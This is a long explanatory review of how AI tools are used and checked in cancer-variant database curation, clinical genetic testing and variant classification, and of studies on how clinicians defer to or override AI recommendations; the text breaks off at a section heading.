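The experts didn't always agree with each other either. When several judged the same claim against the same passages, their agreement was 77.9%. In 88.1% of disagreements, one of the competing answers was "not enough information". One expert might infer a detail that another wanted the paper to state. The model's 89% measures agreement with a reference answer, while the experts' 77.9% measures agreement among themselves, so the two figures don't show that the model outperforms the experts. The experts' figure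 suggests that what happens to some flagged entries will depend on which editor reads them.

Reisle and colleagues also asked experts to assess the explanations that four models gave for their answers. GPT-4.1 did best, with 84% of its explanations helpful and at most slightly flawed. Another 14% had major errors, meaning they contradicted the evidence or themselves, or drew an illogical conclusion. In one, GPT-4.1 stated that a study had tested ibuprofen when it had not. More impressively, Gemini worked out from the DNA change that a variant's name was mistyped in a paper.

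The two Llama models gave helpful explanations in only 39% to 45% of cases, although one of them was the retrained version that chose the right answer most often. An editor who uses the most accurate model may therefore get a better flag but a less helpful explanation. The editor can judge the flag more safely by reading the five retrieved passages than by reading the model's explanation. The passages appear to be good enough for this, since retrieval succeeded in 70 of 75 manually checked cases.

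### Ninety entries and four policies

To see how the checker performs on real content, the researchers reviewed 90 randomly selected CIViC entries by hand.

| | Needed revision | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 73 | 76 |
| All entries | 7 | 83 | 90 |

The sample mixed submitted and accepted entries. To compare policies, we assume that all 90 were new submissions and that an editor who reads an entry always spots any error. The second assumption is optimistic, given how often the experts disagreed.

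| Policy | Entries an editor reads | Sound entries lost | Errors left in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged entry and read the rest | 76 | 10 | 0 |
| Approve every unflagged entry and read the flagged ones | 14 | 0 | 3, labelled as accepted |
| Read only the flagged entries and leave the rest pending | 14 | 0 | 3, labelled as unreviewed |
| Read every entry | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Rejecting every flagged entry is a poor policy because the database loses 10 sound entries to remove four with errors, and editors still have to read 76 entries. The four with errors needed revision and might have been worth keeping once corrected.

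Approving every unflagged entry saves the most work, but three of the seven errors then carry a green label, which means an expert has checked them. CIViC's policy does not allow this. If editors leave the unflagged entries pending instead, readers at least see the yellow warning label, but 73 correct entries stay in an already long queue.

Of these policies, only reading everything loses no sound entries and leaves no errors. Flags still help, because editors can start with the 14 flagged entries, where errors are more common. Reisle and colleagues present their tool as a way to prioritise review while keeping the existing oversight. They also estimate that editors could find more than half of all errors by reading fewer than a fifth of the entries, and an understaffed organisation might take this as permission to skip the rest.

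### How little seven errors can show

The estimate that flags catch more than half of all errors comes from a sample of seven errors, of which flags caught four. The exact binomial 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true values that fit the sample reasonably well, are wide.

| Measure | Result in the sample | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that needed revision | 7 of 90 (7.8%) | 3.2% to 15.4% |
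| Flags that were right (positive predictive value) | 4 of 14 (28.6%) | 8% to 58% |
| Unflagged entries that needed revision | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 0.8% to 11.1% |
| Errors that the checker flagged (sensitivity) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 18% to 90% |

The sample is large enough to suggest that the checker finds errors better than chance. If it had picked 14 of the 90 entries at random, it would have caught four or more of the seven errors only about 1% of the time. But the sample is too small to show whether the checker finds most errors or only a small share of them. If experts had judged just one of the unflagged errors acceptable, the sensitivity would have risen from 57% to 67%.

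Reisle and colleagues also ran the checker on a larger set of 1,431 entries, and it left 1,153 unflagged. At the sample's error rate, about 46 of those unflagged entries would need revision, but the confidence interval runs from about 9 to 128. Checking a larger random sample of unflagged entries would narrow that range.

### What the 278 flags led to

The 1,431 entries were those whose papers had full text in PubMed Central, a free archive, and they included accepted, rejected and submitted items. The checker flagged 278 of them, and an expert reviewed each one. This review gives a firmer estimate of how often a flag is useful than the 14 flags in the sample.

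The researchers set aside 33 flags that they couldn't assess from the full text, either because the archive held only the abstract or because the evidence was in an image or supplementary table, which the checker can't read. Of the remaining 245 flagged entries, 91 (37.1%) were actionable, meaning that editors had already rejected them or that a revision was pending or needed. The other 154 took up the reviewer's time without leading to a change.

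Editors had already rejected 25 of the 91. Those flags show that the checker can agree with an editor, but they don't tell CIViC anything new. Three kinds of problem account for 62 of the other 66 entries:

- In 29 entries, a term was too broad or too narrow. One gave the disease as breast cancer when the case report described breast ductal carcinoma.
- In 17, the curator had recorded a single variant where the entry now needs a complex molecular profile, which describes a combination of variants.
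- In 16, somebody had made a plainer mistake, such as entering colorectal cancer instead of melanoma, naming a drug that the study hadn't tested, or recording that the evidence didn't support an effect when it did.

The plain mistakes are probably the most dangerous for someone choosing a treatment, and the checker found about one for every 15 flags that could be assessed. Many of the other corrections would make an entry more precise without reversing its meaning.

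Editors may have been right to accept the 17 entries that needed a complex profile. CIViC introduced these profiles in January 2023, after curators had entered more than 85% of the database, and the change made such entries outdated. A filter run only on new submissions would miss them. Running it again over accepted content gives editors a reason to reopen decisions that nobody would otherwise question.

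The researchers passed the flagged entries to CIViC's curation team, which corrected some of the content. *CIViC MCP* describes software, including a chatbot on CIViC's website, that lets language models query the database and summarise its entries, so a mistaken entry could end up in an AI-written answer to a clinician who never opens the entry.

### AI in other biological databases

Major databases commonly require human approval, as CIViC does. Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, reviewed AI-assisted curation at resources that two international programmes recognise as core infrastructure for biology. They knew of none that adds AI-extracted data without human oversight. The Gene Ontology, which uses a standard vocabulary to describe what genes do, requires a trained curator to check each association that an AI extracts from a paper before accepting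 it as experimental evidence. Researchers have inferred more than a billion other associations from its 1.2 million manually curated ones, so one mistake can lead to many more.

Some tools do more of the work than CIViC-Fact. GOFlowLLM reads papers about microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) and proposes new Gene Ontology entries. It processed 6,996 papers in under 57 hours and proposed 1,826 entries. In a sample, curators agreed with the proposed term in 86.7% of cases and found the extracted evidence adequate in 93.3%.

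Wood and colleagues reported a time saving of around 80%, partly because curators could usually decide from the extracted text without opening the paper. However, a curator who sees only the sentences the software selected can catch a wrong term but may miss a qualification elsewhere in the paper. CIViC's policy requires contributors to read the source themselves.

Databases have given AI more freedom with descriptive text than with data. By March 2024, InterPro, a database of protein families, held more than 3,000 AI-generated summaries. RNAcentral, which covers RNA molecules that don't code for proteins, offers over 4,600. A language model checks each RNAcentral summary against its source sentences and rewrites it up to four times if it fails. This raises the pass rate from about 85% to 97%, but because the model does the checking, a pass isn't equivalent to an expert's approval.

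Human review also depends on a small workforce. Wood and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 to 200 full-time professional curators worldwide, and report that many organisations expect to be temporarily less productive while their curators evaluate new AI tools. Reviewers' experience also matters. When editors assessed definitions written by the AI tool DRAGON-AI, the more experienced ones were better at finding flaws.

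## From a ranked variant to a signed genetic report

A laboratory that tests a patient's DNA can consult databases such as CIViC, but it has to reach its own conclusion about that patient's variants. Suppose a six-year-old girl has seizures and delayed speech, and her neurologist orders an exome, a test that sequences the protein-coding parts of the genome.

| Step | Who or what decides | If the step goes wrong for the causal variant |
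|---|---|---|
| Variant calling | Software, with settings the laboratory chose | The variant is missing from the data that every later step uses |
| Filtering | Rules that laboratory staff set | The variant stays on file, but nobody sees it unless someone changes the rules |
| AI ranking | Software, using the patient's recorded symptoms | The variant may rank below the point where the analyst stops reading |
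| Evidence gathering | Laboratory scientists, sometimes with a language model | A decisive paper goes unread |
| Classification | A scientist proposes a class | The report calls the variant uncertain or leaves it out |
| Sign-out | The laboratory director or a qualified colleague | The laboratory issues a report without the diagnosis |
| Use of the report | The patient's clinician | The family may believe that the test ruled out a genetic cause |

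### Losing a variant before anyone sees it

Variant calling compares the girl's DNA with a reference sequence and lists the differences. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a patient with early psychosis whose list left out a deletion on chromosome 22. A language model linked a run of poor-quality calls there with the patient's heart, immune and developmental problems and suggested the deletion. Further sequencing confirmed it. The poor-quality calls were traces of the deletion, but exome data contain no trace of a variant in DNA that the test doesn't cover.

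Filters remove variants that are too common to cause a rare disease or that seem unlikely to affect a protein. Hundreds can still need manual review, according to *aiDIVA*, a paper on a tool that ranks variants. Ranking software compares each variant and its gene with the patient's symptoms, which clinicians or laboratory staff enter in standard terms. If the neurologist mentions the girl's seizures but not her speech, the software has fewer symptoms to compare.

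When a filter drops a causal variant, nothing flags the error. The analyst reviews a list without the variant, and the director signs a report that lists no cause. A later reanalysis can recover the variant if somebody requests one.

### Two ways to shorten the list

In *Balancing automation and expertise*, Madenidou, Rice and colleagues (2026) analysed exomes from 120 patients with lupus or a related autoimmune disease and 20 healthy people. Each person had about 163,000 variants. The researchers shortened these lists in two ways, both on the commercial platform Emedgene. In one, the platform's AI labelled some variants "most likely" to explain the patient's symptoms. In the other, the expert-guided method, they chose filters based on each variant's provisional classification and its effect on the protein.

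They then narrowed both lists to known lupus genes and to variants already in ClinVar, a public archive of variant classifications, before checking the remaining variants' frequency and the literature.

| | AI "most likely" list | Expert-guided filters |
|---|---|---|
| Variants shortlisted | 2,906 | 8,391 |
| In known lupus genes | 451 | 1,569 |
| Also in ClinVar | 78 | 56 |
| Patients with a clear single-gene cause | 2 | The same 2 |
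| *CYBB* variant in three women | Only on the "candidates" list | Found |
| Single-copy *ADA2* variant in one patient | Only on the "candidates" list | Found |

One of the two clear cases had a damaging variant in both copies of the gene *PEPD*. The other was a man with a damaging variant in *CYBB*, which is on the X chromosome. Three women had the same *CYBB* variant, but women have a second X chromosome, so its role in their illness is unproven. The importance of the *ADA2* variant is also unclear, because the known disease requires both copies of the gene to be faulty. The AI had put all four findings on a second list, so an analyst who read only the "most likely" list would have missed them.

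The expert filters had gaps too. The AI list contained 338 variants that lie outside the standard splice sites but might still disrupt how a cell splices a gene's message together. The experts' list contained none because their filters excluded that type. If one of those variants had caused a patient's disease, the expert-guided method would have missed it.

Two diagnoses are too few to show that the AI list is safe. Finding two out of two is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 16% to 100%, and the comparison can't reveal a cause that both methods missed. The AI also labelled an average of 15 variants per healthy person as "most likely". The label therefore ranks variants within one person and does not mean that any of them is likely to cause disease.

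Madenidou and colleagues estimate that the shorter list would save 457 hours, assuming five minutes of manual review for every shortlisted variant. In their own workflow, however, staff could remove most variants by filtering a spreadsheet. This left 78 variants for closer review with the AI method and 56 with the expert method, so at five minutes each the AI method would have taken slightly longer at that stage.

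### The ACMG/AMP framework

Scientists next gather evidence on the few variants that could explain the girl's condition. Many laboratories assess it with a 2015 framework that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published jointly with another professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). Its criteria cover how common a variant is, whether affected relatives carry it, what laboratory experiments show, and what software predicts. Each criterion counts as evidence for or against the variant causing disease and has a strength. The original framework uses a set of rules to combine these strengths and place the variant in one of the five classes, from benign to pathogenic.

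*Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (Tavtigian et al., 2020) replaced the guidelines' rules for combining evidence with a sum of points. Supporting evidence gives 1 point, moderate evidence 2, strong evidence 4 and very strong evidence 8. Evidence against disease gives negative points.

The points represent odds. The model starts from a 10% probability that a variant causes disease, and each point roughly doubles the odds:

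Odds multiplier = 350^(points ÷ 8)

Probability = (0.1 × odds multiplier) ÷ (0.1 × odds multiplier + 0.9)

| Total points | Class | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | Above 99% |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 90% to 99% |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance | 10% to 81% |
| −1 to −6 | Likely benign | 5% to 0.1% |
| −7 or less | Benign | Below 0.1% |

The four organisations preparing a new edition, version 4.0, appear not to have published it by early October 2026. ClinGen, a US-funded programme that curates evidence on genes and variants, labels its version 4.0 calculator as a draft and not for clinical use. According to an ACMG (2025) conference session description, version 4.0 keeps the five classes and makes points the standard method. Laboratories should continue to use the 2015 framework and its later refinements for patient reports.

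### A variant with five points

Suppose the girl has a missense variant, which changes a single building block of a protein, in a gene linked to seizures. Almost no one in population databases has the variant, and this rarity counts for 1 point. A computational predictor gives it a very high score.

In 2015, the framework treated predictions as supporting evidence only. Researchers have since calibrated several predictors against variants of known effect, and the highest scores from some of them now count as strong evidence. The girl's variant therefore gets 4 points for the prediction, which brings its total to 5.

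The variant is still of uncertain significance, because likely pathogenic starts at a score of 6. Under the model, it has about an 81% probability of causing disease, so roughly one in five variants with this score would be harmless. A family might act on those odds, such as by testing a pregnancy, which is a reason for the laboratory not to report the variant as likely pathogenic.

| New evidence | Change | New total | Class |
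|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with limited validation shows a damaged protein | +1 | 6 | Likely pathogenic |
| Tests show that neither parent carries the variant | Up to +4 | Up to 9 | Likely pathogenic |
| Well-validated experiment shows a normal protein | −4 | 1 | Uncertain significance |
| The same normal result, plus strong evidence from healthy carriers | −8 | −3 | Likely benign |

Several people contribute to this result. The neurologist or a genetic counsellor arranges samples from the parents. A laboratory scientist judges whether the experiment was good enough to count as evidence and how closely the girl's symptoms match the known disease. The director decides whether to accept the proposed class. Because the total is one point below the threshold, each of these judgements could change the report.

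Qualified people can also disagree when they have the same evidence. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, a poster by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues for the ACMG's 2026 meeting, describes a pilot in which curators from clinical laboratories received 30 variants and a common set of evidence. For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of curators agreed on whether the variant was at least likely pathogenic, uncertain, or at least likely benign. But when they classified one deletion that should have scored 7 points, 16 curators called it likely pathogenic and ten called it uncertain.

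The pilot also included a missense variant that reached 8 points on evidence labelled "predict data only". All 25 curators who classified it called it likely pathogenic. The poster doesn't define the label, so it is unclear whether software alone could get a variant classified as likely pathogenic under version 4.0. If the final edition allows this, the laboratory's choice of predictor will matter more, and the person signing the report will have less independent evidence to check the prediction against.

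### What language models get wrong about evidence

Saadat and Fellay (2026), in *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, tested whether two models could read papers on laboratory experiments as ClinGen's experts had. The models first had to find the right variant in each paper, which is hard because scientists may write the same variant in several ways. They failed to match the variant in 26% to 30% of the variant–paper pairs, and the system was designed to give no decision in those cases.

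When the better model, o4-mini, gave a direction, it was right 96% of the time. That figure is inflated because most of the experiments supported disease. Among variants whose experiments showed no damage, o4-mini was right in 83% of cases and the weaker gpt-4o-mini in 37%. Both models got the strength of the evidence right only about a third of the time. A correct direction with the wrong strength can still put a variant in the wrong class, since supporting evidence counts for 1 point and strong evidence for 4.

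A model that wrongly reports that a paper meets a criterion would move the girl's variant from uncertain to likely pathogenic, because one extra point is enough. In *CGBENCH*, Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) found errors of this kind. Experts had judged about 43% of the criteria in the test to be met, but several models reported that about two thirds were. These models are at least a generation old and newer ones may do better, but a laboratory can run the same test on the model it plans to use.

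More specialised software performs better in its developers' own tests. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinGeX, which gives a language model 105 tools for tasks such as searching databases and applying guidelines. In one part of the study, 15 professionals analysed variants criterion by criterion. An expert panel judged 22.2% of their conclusions substantially correct when they worked unaided, 15.6% with the general chatbot DeepSeek, and 51.1% with ClinGeX. The median time fell from 60 minutes unaided to 15 with ClinGeX. Nearly half of the conclusions reached with ClinGeX were still not substantially correct, so a director could not safely sign them without checking.

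Another option is to limit the model's task. *OtoVCE* (Ye, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses a language model to extract evidence about hearing-loss variants and leaves the scoring to a fixed set of rules. A reviewer can then compare each extracted statement with its source paper and recalculate the total. This makes errors in the score easier to find, though the reviewer still has to open the paper.

### Who signs

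In the United States, laboratories that report results for patient care must follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). For complex tests such as exome sequencing, the laboratory director is normally a physician or a doctoral-level scientist with specified training and experience. Directors can delegate work to qualified staff but remain responsible for ensuring it is done properly. They must also ensure that reports contain the information needed to interpret the result and that clinicians can consult someone about it.

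CLIA explicitly requires a signature on tissue pathology reports, but it has no separate specialty for molecular genetics. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits many US laboratories, fills this gap by expecting the director or a qualified designee to review and sign molecular reports that involve interpretation. By contrast, some laboratories automatically release routine blood results that fall within set limits.

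UK laboratories usually seek accreditation under the international standard ISO 15189, which requires authorised staff to review results before release. For genetic reports, the reviewer is typically a registered clinical scientist, who need not be a physician. England also requires more data sharing than the United States. According to the UK's Association for Clinical Genomic Science (ACGS, 2024), NHS laboratories in England must submit variants to ClinVar, where their classifications can be compared with those of other laboratories.

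### What to validate before using an AI tool

Under CLIA, a laboratory that develops its own test or modifies an authorised one must establish how well the test performs before reporting patient results. It must measure accuracy, precision, analytical sensitivity and analytical specificity, among other things. These rules predate today's AI, and a laboratory has to work out how to apply them to software that ranks variants or reads papers.

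The most important check on a ranking tool is whether it ranks known causal variants high enough for an analyst to review them. Staff can rerun solved cases and record where the right variant appears and whether an analyst would normally stop before reaching it. Even if the tool misses none in 60 cases, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. The test cases should include deletions, splicing variants and patients of different ancestries, because good results with common types of variant in one population may not apply to others.

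Performance can also differ between diseases. OpenAI reports that when a language model was run twice on solved cases, both runs found the right diagnosis in 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions, but in only 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease. A laboratory that relied on the first result would expect to miss about 6% of diagnoses, but could miss about 21% in patients with neuromuscular disease.

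Running each case more than once tests precision. In ClinGeX's benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that repeat runs were 88% to 94% consistent, depending on the task. The laboratory should record the software version, settings and databases, and repeat the checks when any of these change. Otherwise the director is signing results from a system that nobody has tested in its current form.

### Reporting uncertain variants

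After classifying a variant, the laboratory must decide whether to report it. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ACMG's voluntary guidance. Laboratories should generally report an uncertain variant if it could explain the patient's symptoms, but not if they found it while screening a healthy person, in whom it is much less likely to matter.

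The girl's variant belongs in her report because she has seizures and the gene is linked to them. The ACMG encourages laboratories to state which further tests, such as testing the parents, could settle whether a variant is harmful. Reporting the variant also makes those tests possible. Many harmful variants occur in only one family, so evidence may never accumulate if the laboratory doesn't report the finding.

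About a third of reports from multigene tests include an uncertain variant. When laboratories later reclassify such variants, 75% to 95% move towards benign. A clinician who treats every uncertain result as a probable diagnosis will therefore usually be wrong. The ACMG recommends dividing uncertain variants into low, middle and high groups so that clinicians can focus on those closest to likely pathogenic. In the draft of version 4.0, a variant with a total of 5 points falls in the high group.

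Mighton and colleagues also surveyed 828 people, mostly clinicians and laboratory staff. The 36 respondents from patient groups generally wanted laboratories to report uncertain variants in more situations than the professionals did. They came from advocacy organisations and may not be typical of patients, but their answers show that some patients would contest a decision to withhold a result.

The clinician then decides what to do with the report. The neurologist might order tests for the parents but should not change the girl's treatment based on the uncertain variant alone. The National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC, 2026) holds in a position statement that genetic counsellors remain responsible when they use AI. They must disclose its use, verify that its information is accurate, validate clinical interpretations and ensure that care decisions are appropriate. A counsellor who asks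 a chatbot to explain the girl's report therefore has to check the answer before passing it on. The statement doesn't define how much checking is enough.

### Patients who reanalyse their own genomes

A family without a diagnosis may not want to wait for the laboratory to reanalyze the data. US privacy law usually entitles patients to the genetic data that a laboratory still holds, and CLIA requires laboratories to keep enough data to allow reanalysis for at least two years. The family can request the file, give it to a consumer AI tool and ask what is wrong.

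Families have some reason to look for a diagnosis themselves. OpenAI describes work in which researchers used a language model to reanalyse 376 unsolved cases, and physicians then established 18 diagnoses. Seven of these had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the records the team reviewed. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. A family might find such an answer by searching newer information than the laboratory had.

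But the study doesn't show that families can do this safely by themselves. The researchers gave the model carefully recorded symptoms and a filtered list of variants, and at least two team members reviewed each candidate. The researchers did not measure how much work the wrong suggestions caused. OpenAI warns patients against using the results as a reason to diagnose themselves with its models.

A consumer tool given a full file has far more variants to choose from, and a question that assumes a genetic cause can lead it to name one. In the lupus study, even software built for this purpose labelled 15 variants "most likely" in the average healthy person. The file may also contain sequencing errors or lack the causal variant, so a chatbot's failure to find anything can't rule out a genetic disease.

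A family that finds a plausible variant should take its exact name and the supporting papers to a clinician or genetic counsellor. A CLIA-certified laboratory then needs to confirm that the variant is present, preferably in a new sample. A qualified scientist has to classify it using the patient's symptoms and family history, and a clinician has to decide whether it explains the illness. The researchers in the reanalysis study applied similar conditions before counting a finding as a diagnosis. Until these steps are complete, the family should not stop a medicine, schedule surgery or test relatives because of the chatbot's answer.

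## How a machine's answer changes the reviewer's judgement

Organisations that promise that a person will make the final decision rely on that person to notice when the software is wrong. But reviewers may accept a wrong answer, overlook a problem the software did not flag, or dismiss a correct alert after too many false ones. Over time they may also lose the skill they need to check the software. Researchers have mostly tested whether reviewers accept wrong answers, usually with written cases or stored images.

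### Accepting a wrong answer

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

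The researchers had made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong on 30% of images. The experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can sway a reader, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested models with a systematic bias, meaning that they repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. In their randomised study of 457 clinicians, the biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to *From model failure to system harm*. That left accuracy at 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and the difference was not statistically significant.

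More recent trials have used language models, which give advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

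Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole gap came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. Participants didn't have to look at the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether these physicians would have done better alone.

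*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below their accuracy without AI.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, which laboratories use to judge whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. In 67 of 560 AI-supported estimates, the expert moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

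Warnings can reduce the harm from relying too heavily on AI recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians. Those who saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal beside each ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendation.

### Showing the reviewer the evidence

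US law exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules partly because a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use that basis. They built CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. They first answered each question without help, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

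Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they saw support in the sources made a large difference when they and CORA disagreed:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (77%) | 17 of 50 switched (34%) |
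| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (35%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92%) |

A citation that seems to support a wrong answer can therefore make a reviewer who checks it less likely to catch the error. However, the second row contains only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged for themselves whether the citations supported the answers, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

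Explanations have produced mixed results too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. A bare diagnosis or a ranked list of five possibilities brought no statistically significant gain.

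When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it in a list of five diagnoses still gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The figure was 25% to 31% with a bare diagnosis and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. The FDA's 2022 guidance favoured lists of options over a single answer, but this result suggests that a list doesn't necessarily make a clinician more critical. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can create an illusion of completeness.

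The formats also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, but when it listed possible diagnoses, the top one was right in only 65%. When the researchers compared only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage. Some of its lead probably came from better advice, so a hospital shouldn't assume that adding reasoning to any product will help reviewers catch its mistakes.

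### Overlooking what the software left unmarked

A missing flag can also influence a reader. Mammography researchers noticed this with older detection software that marked suspicious spots on the image. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had read correctly without the software. It also cites a population-scale study in which accuracy was 0.871 with such software and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That measure combines missed cancers with false alarms, so it can't show how much of the difference came from unmarked cancers.

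Recent evidence is more limited. The doctors in the Geneva study of head scans never saw the software's output, so the study can't show whether a missing flag would have made them less careful.

A trial in Kenya found a possible sign of the problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers (mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma) at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. About half worked with a GPT-4o tool that read their notes during the consultation and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. These officers were somewhat less likely to identify patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes than colleagues without the tool (odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98).

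A green signal may have reassured them too much. The researchers suggest, more favourably, that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes. The result could also be due to chance, because the trial measured many secondary outcomes without adjusting for their number.

### Ignoring correct alerts

A sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records, became the standard example of alert overload. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. At the threshold tested, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, yet missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged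 patients to find one with sepsis.

Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of an early version of the model at one health system. The workload they calculated could plausibly exhaust anyone's attention, but they didn't measure how clinicians responded to it.

In the Kenyan trial, six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the tool raised when it classified something in the clinical officer's notes as incorrect or harmful. They considered 91.8% of the tool's recommendations definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

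False alarms can hardly explain why the officers ignored so many alerts, because most of these alerts were sound. The officers were free to ignore the tool, and they may have disagreed with its advice, lacked time, or known something about the patient that wasn't in the notes.

The physicians also judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions to follow or not follow the advice were clinically unjustified. Officers refused only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned alerts they had fully or partly followed. The 71.6% is therefore not a rate of wrongly ignored alerts. A hospital that counts only overrides would miss partial compliance, which was the most common response here.

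The tool had little or no effect on patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in favour of the tool, but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no effect. Reviewers were more likely to rate diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when officers had the tool. An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a nearly identical tool.

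### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who rarely works unaided may become worse at spotting the machine's mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight growths in the bowel. Among colonoscopies performed without AI, they compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, before and after the centres introduced the technology.

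The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Lower detection matters because patients whose adenomas are missed are more likely to develop cancer later.

The study was observational, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* against blaming AI alone. He said other factors may have contributed, including the number of colonoscopies, since a heavier workload could also lower detection. Another commentator, on the UK's Science Media Centre, warned that requiring experts to supervise AI offers less protection than it seems to if they put less effort into their own decisions after it is introduced.

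*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI. The two studies share an author, Yuichi Mori, but reached different results.

| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
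| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, the inexperienced group was no better or worse after the AI period than before it, with an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). The experienced group's was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). These intervals exclude a fall as large as the Polish study's best estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, but do not rule out a smaller one. The comparison is rough because the Norwegian doctors recorded larger polyps of any type, while the Polish study counted adenomas. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

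The experienced Norwegians had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. Skill loss is plausible but unsettled. Both studies concern a visual search task, so neither can show what happens to a geneticist who stops reading papers because a language model summarises them.

### The pair against the better of the two

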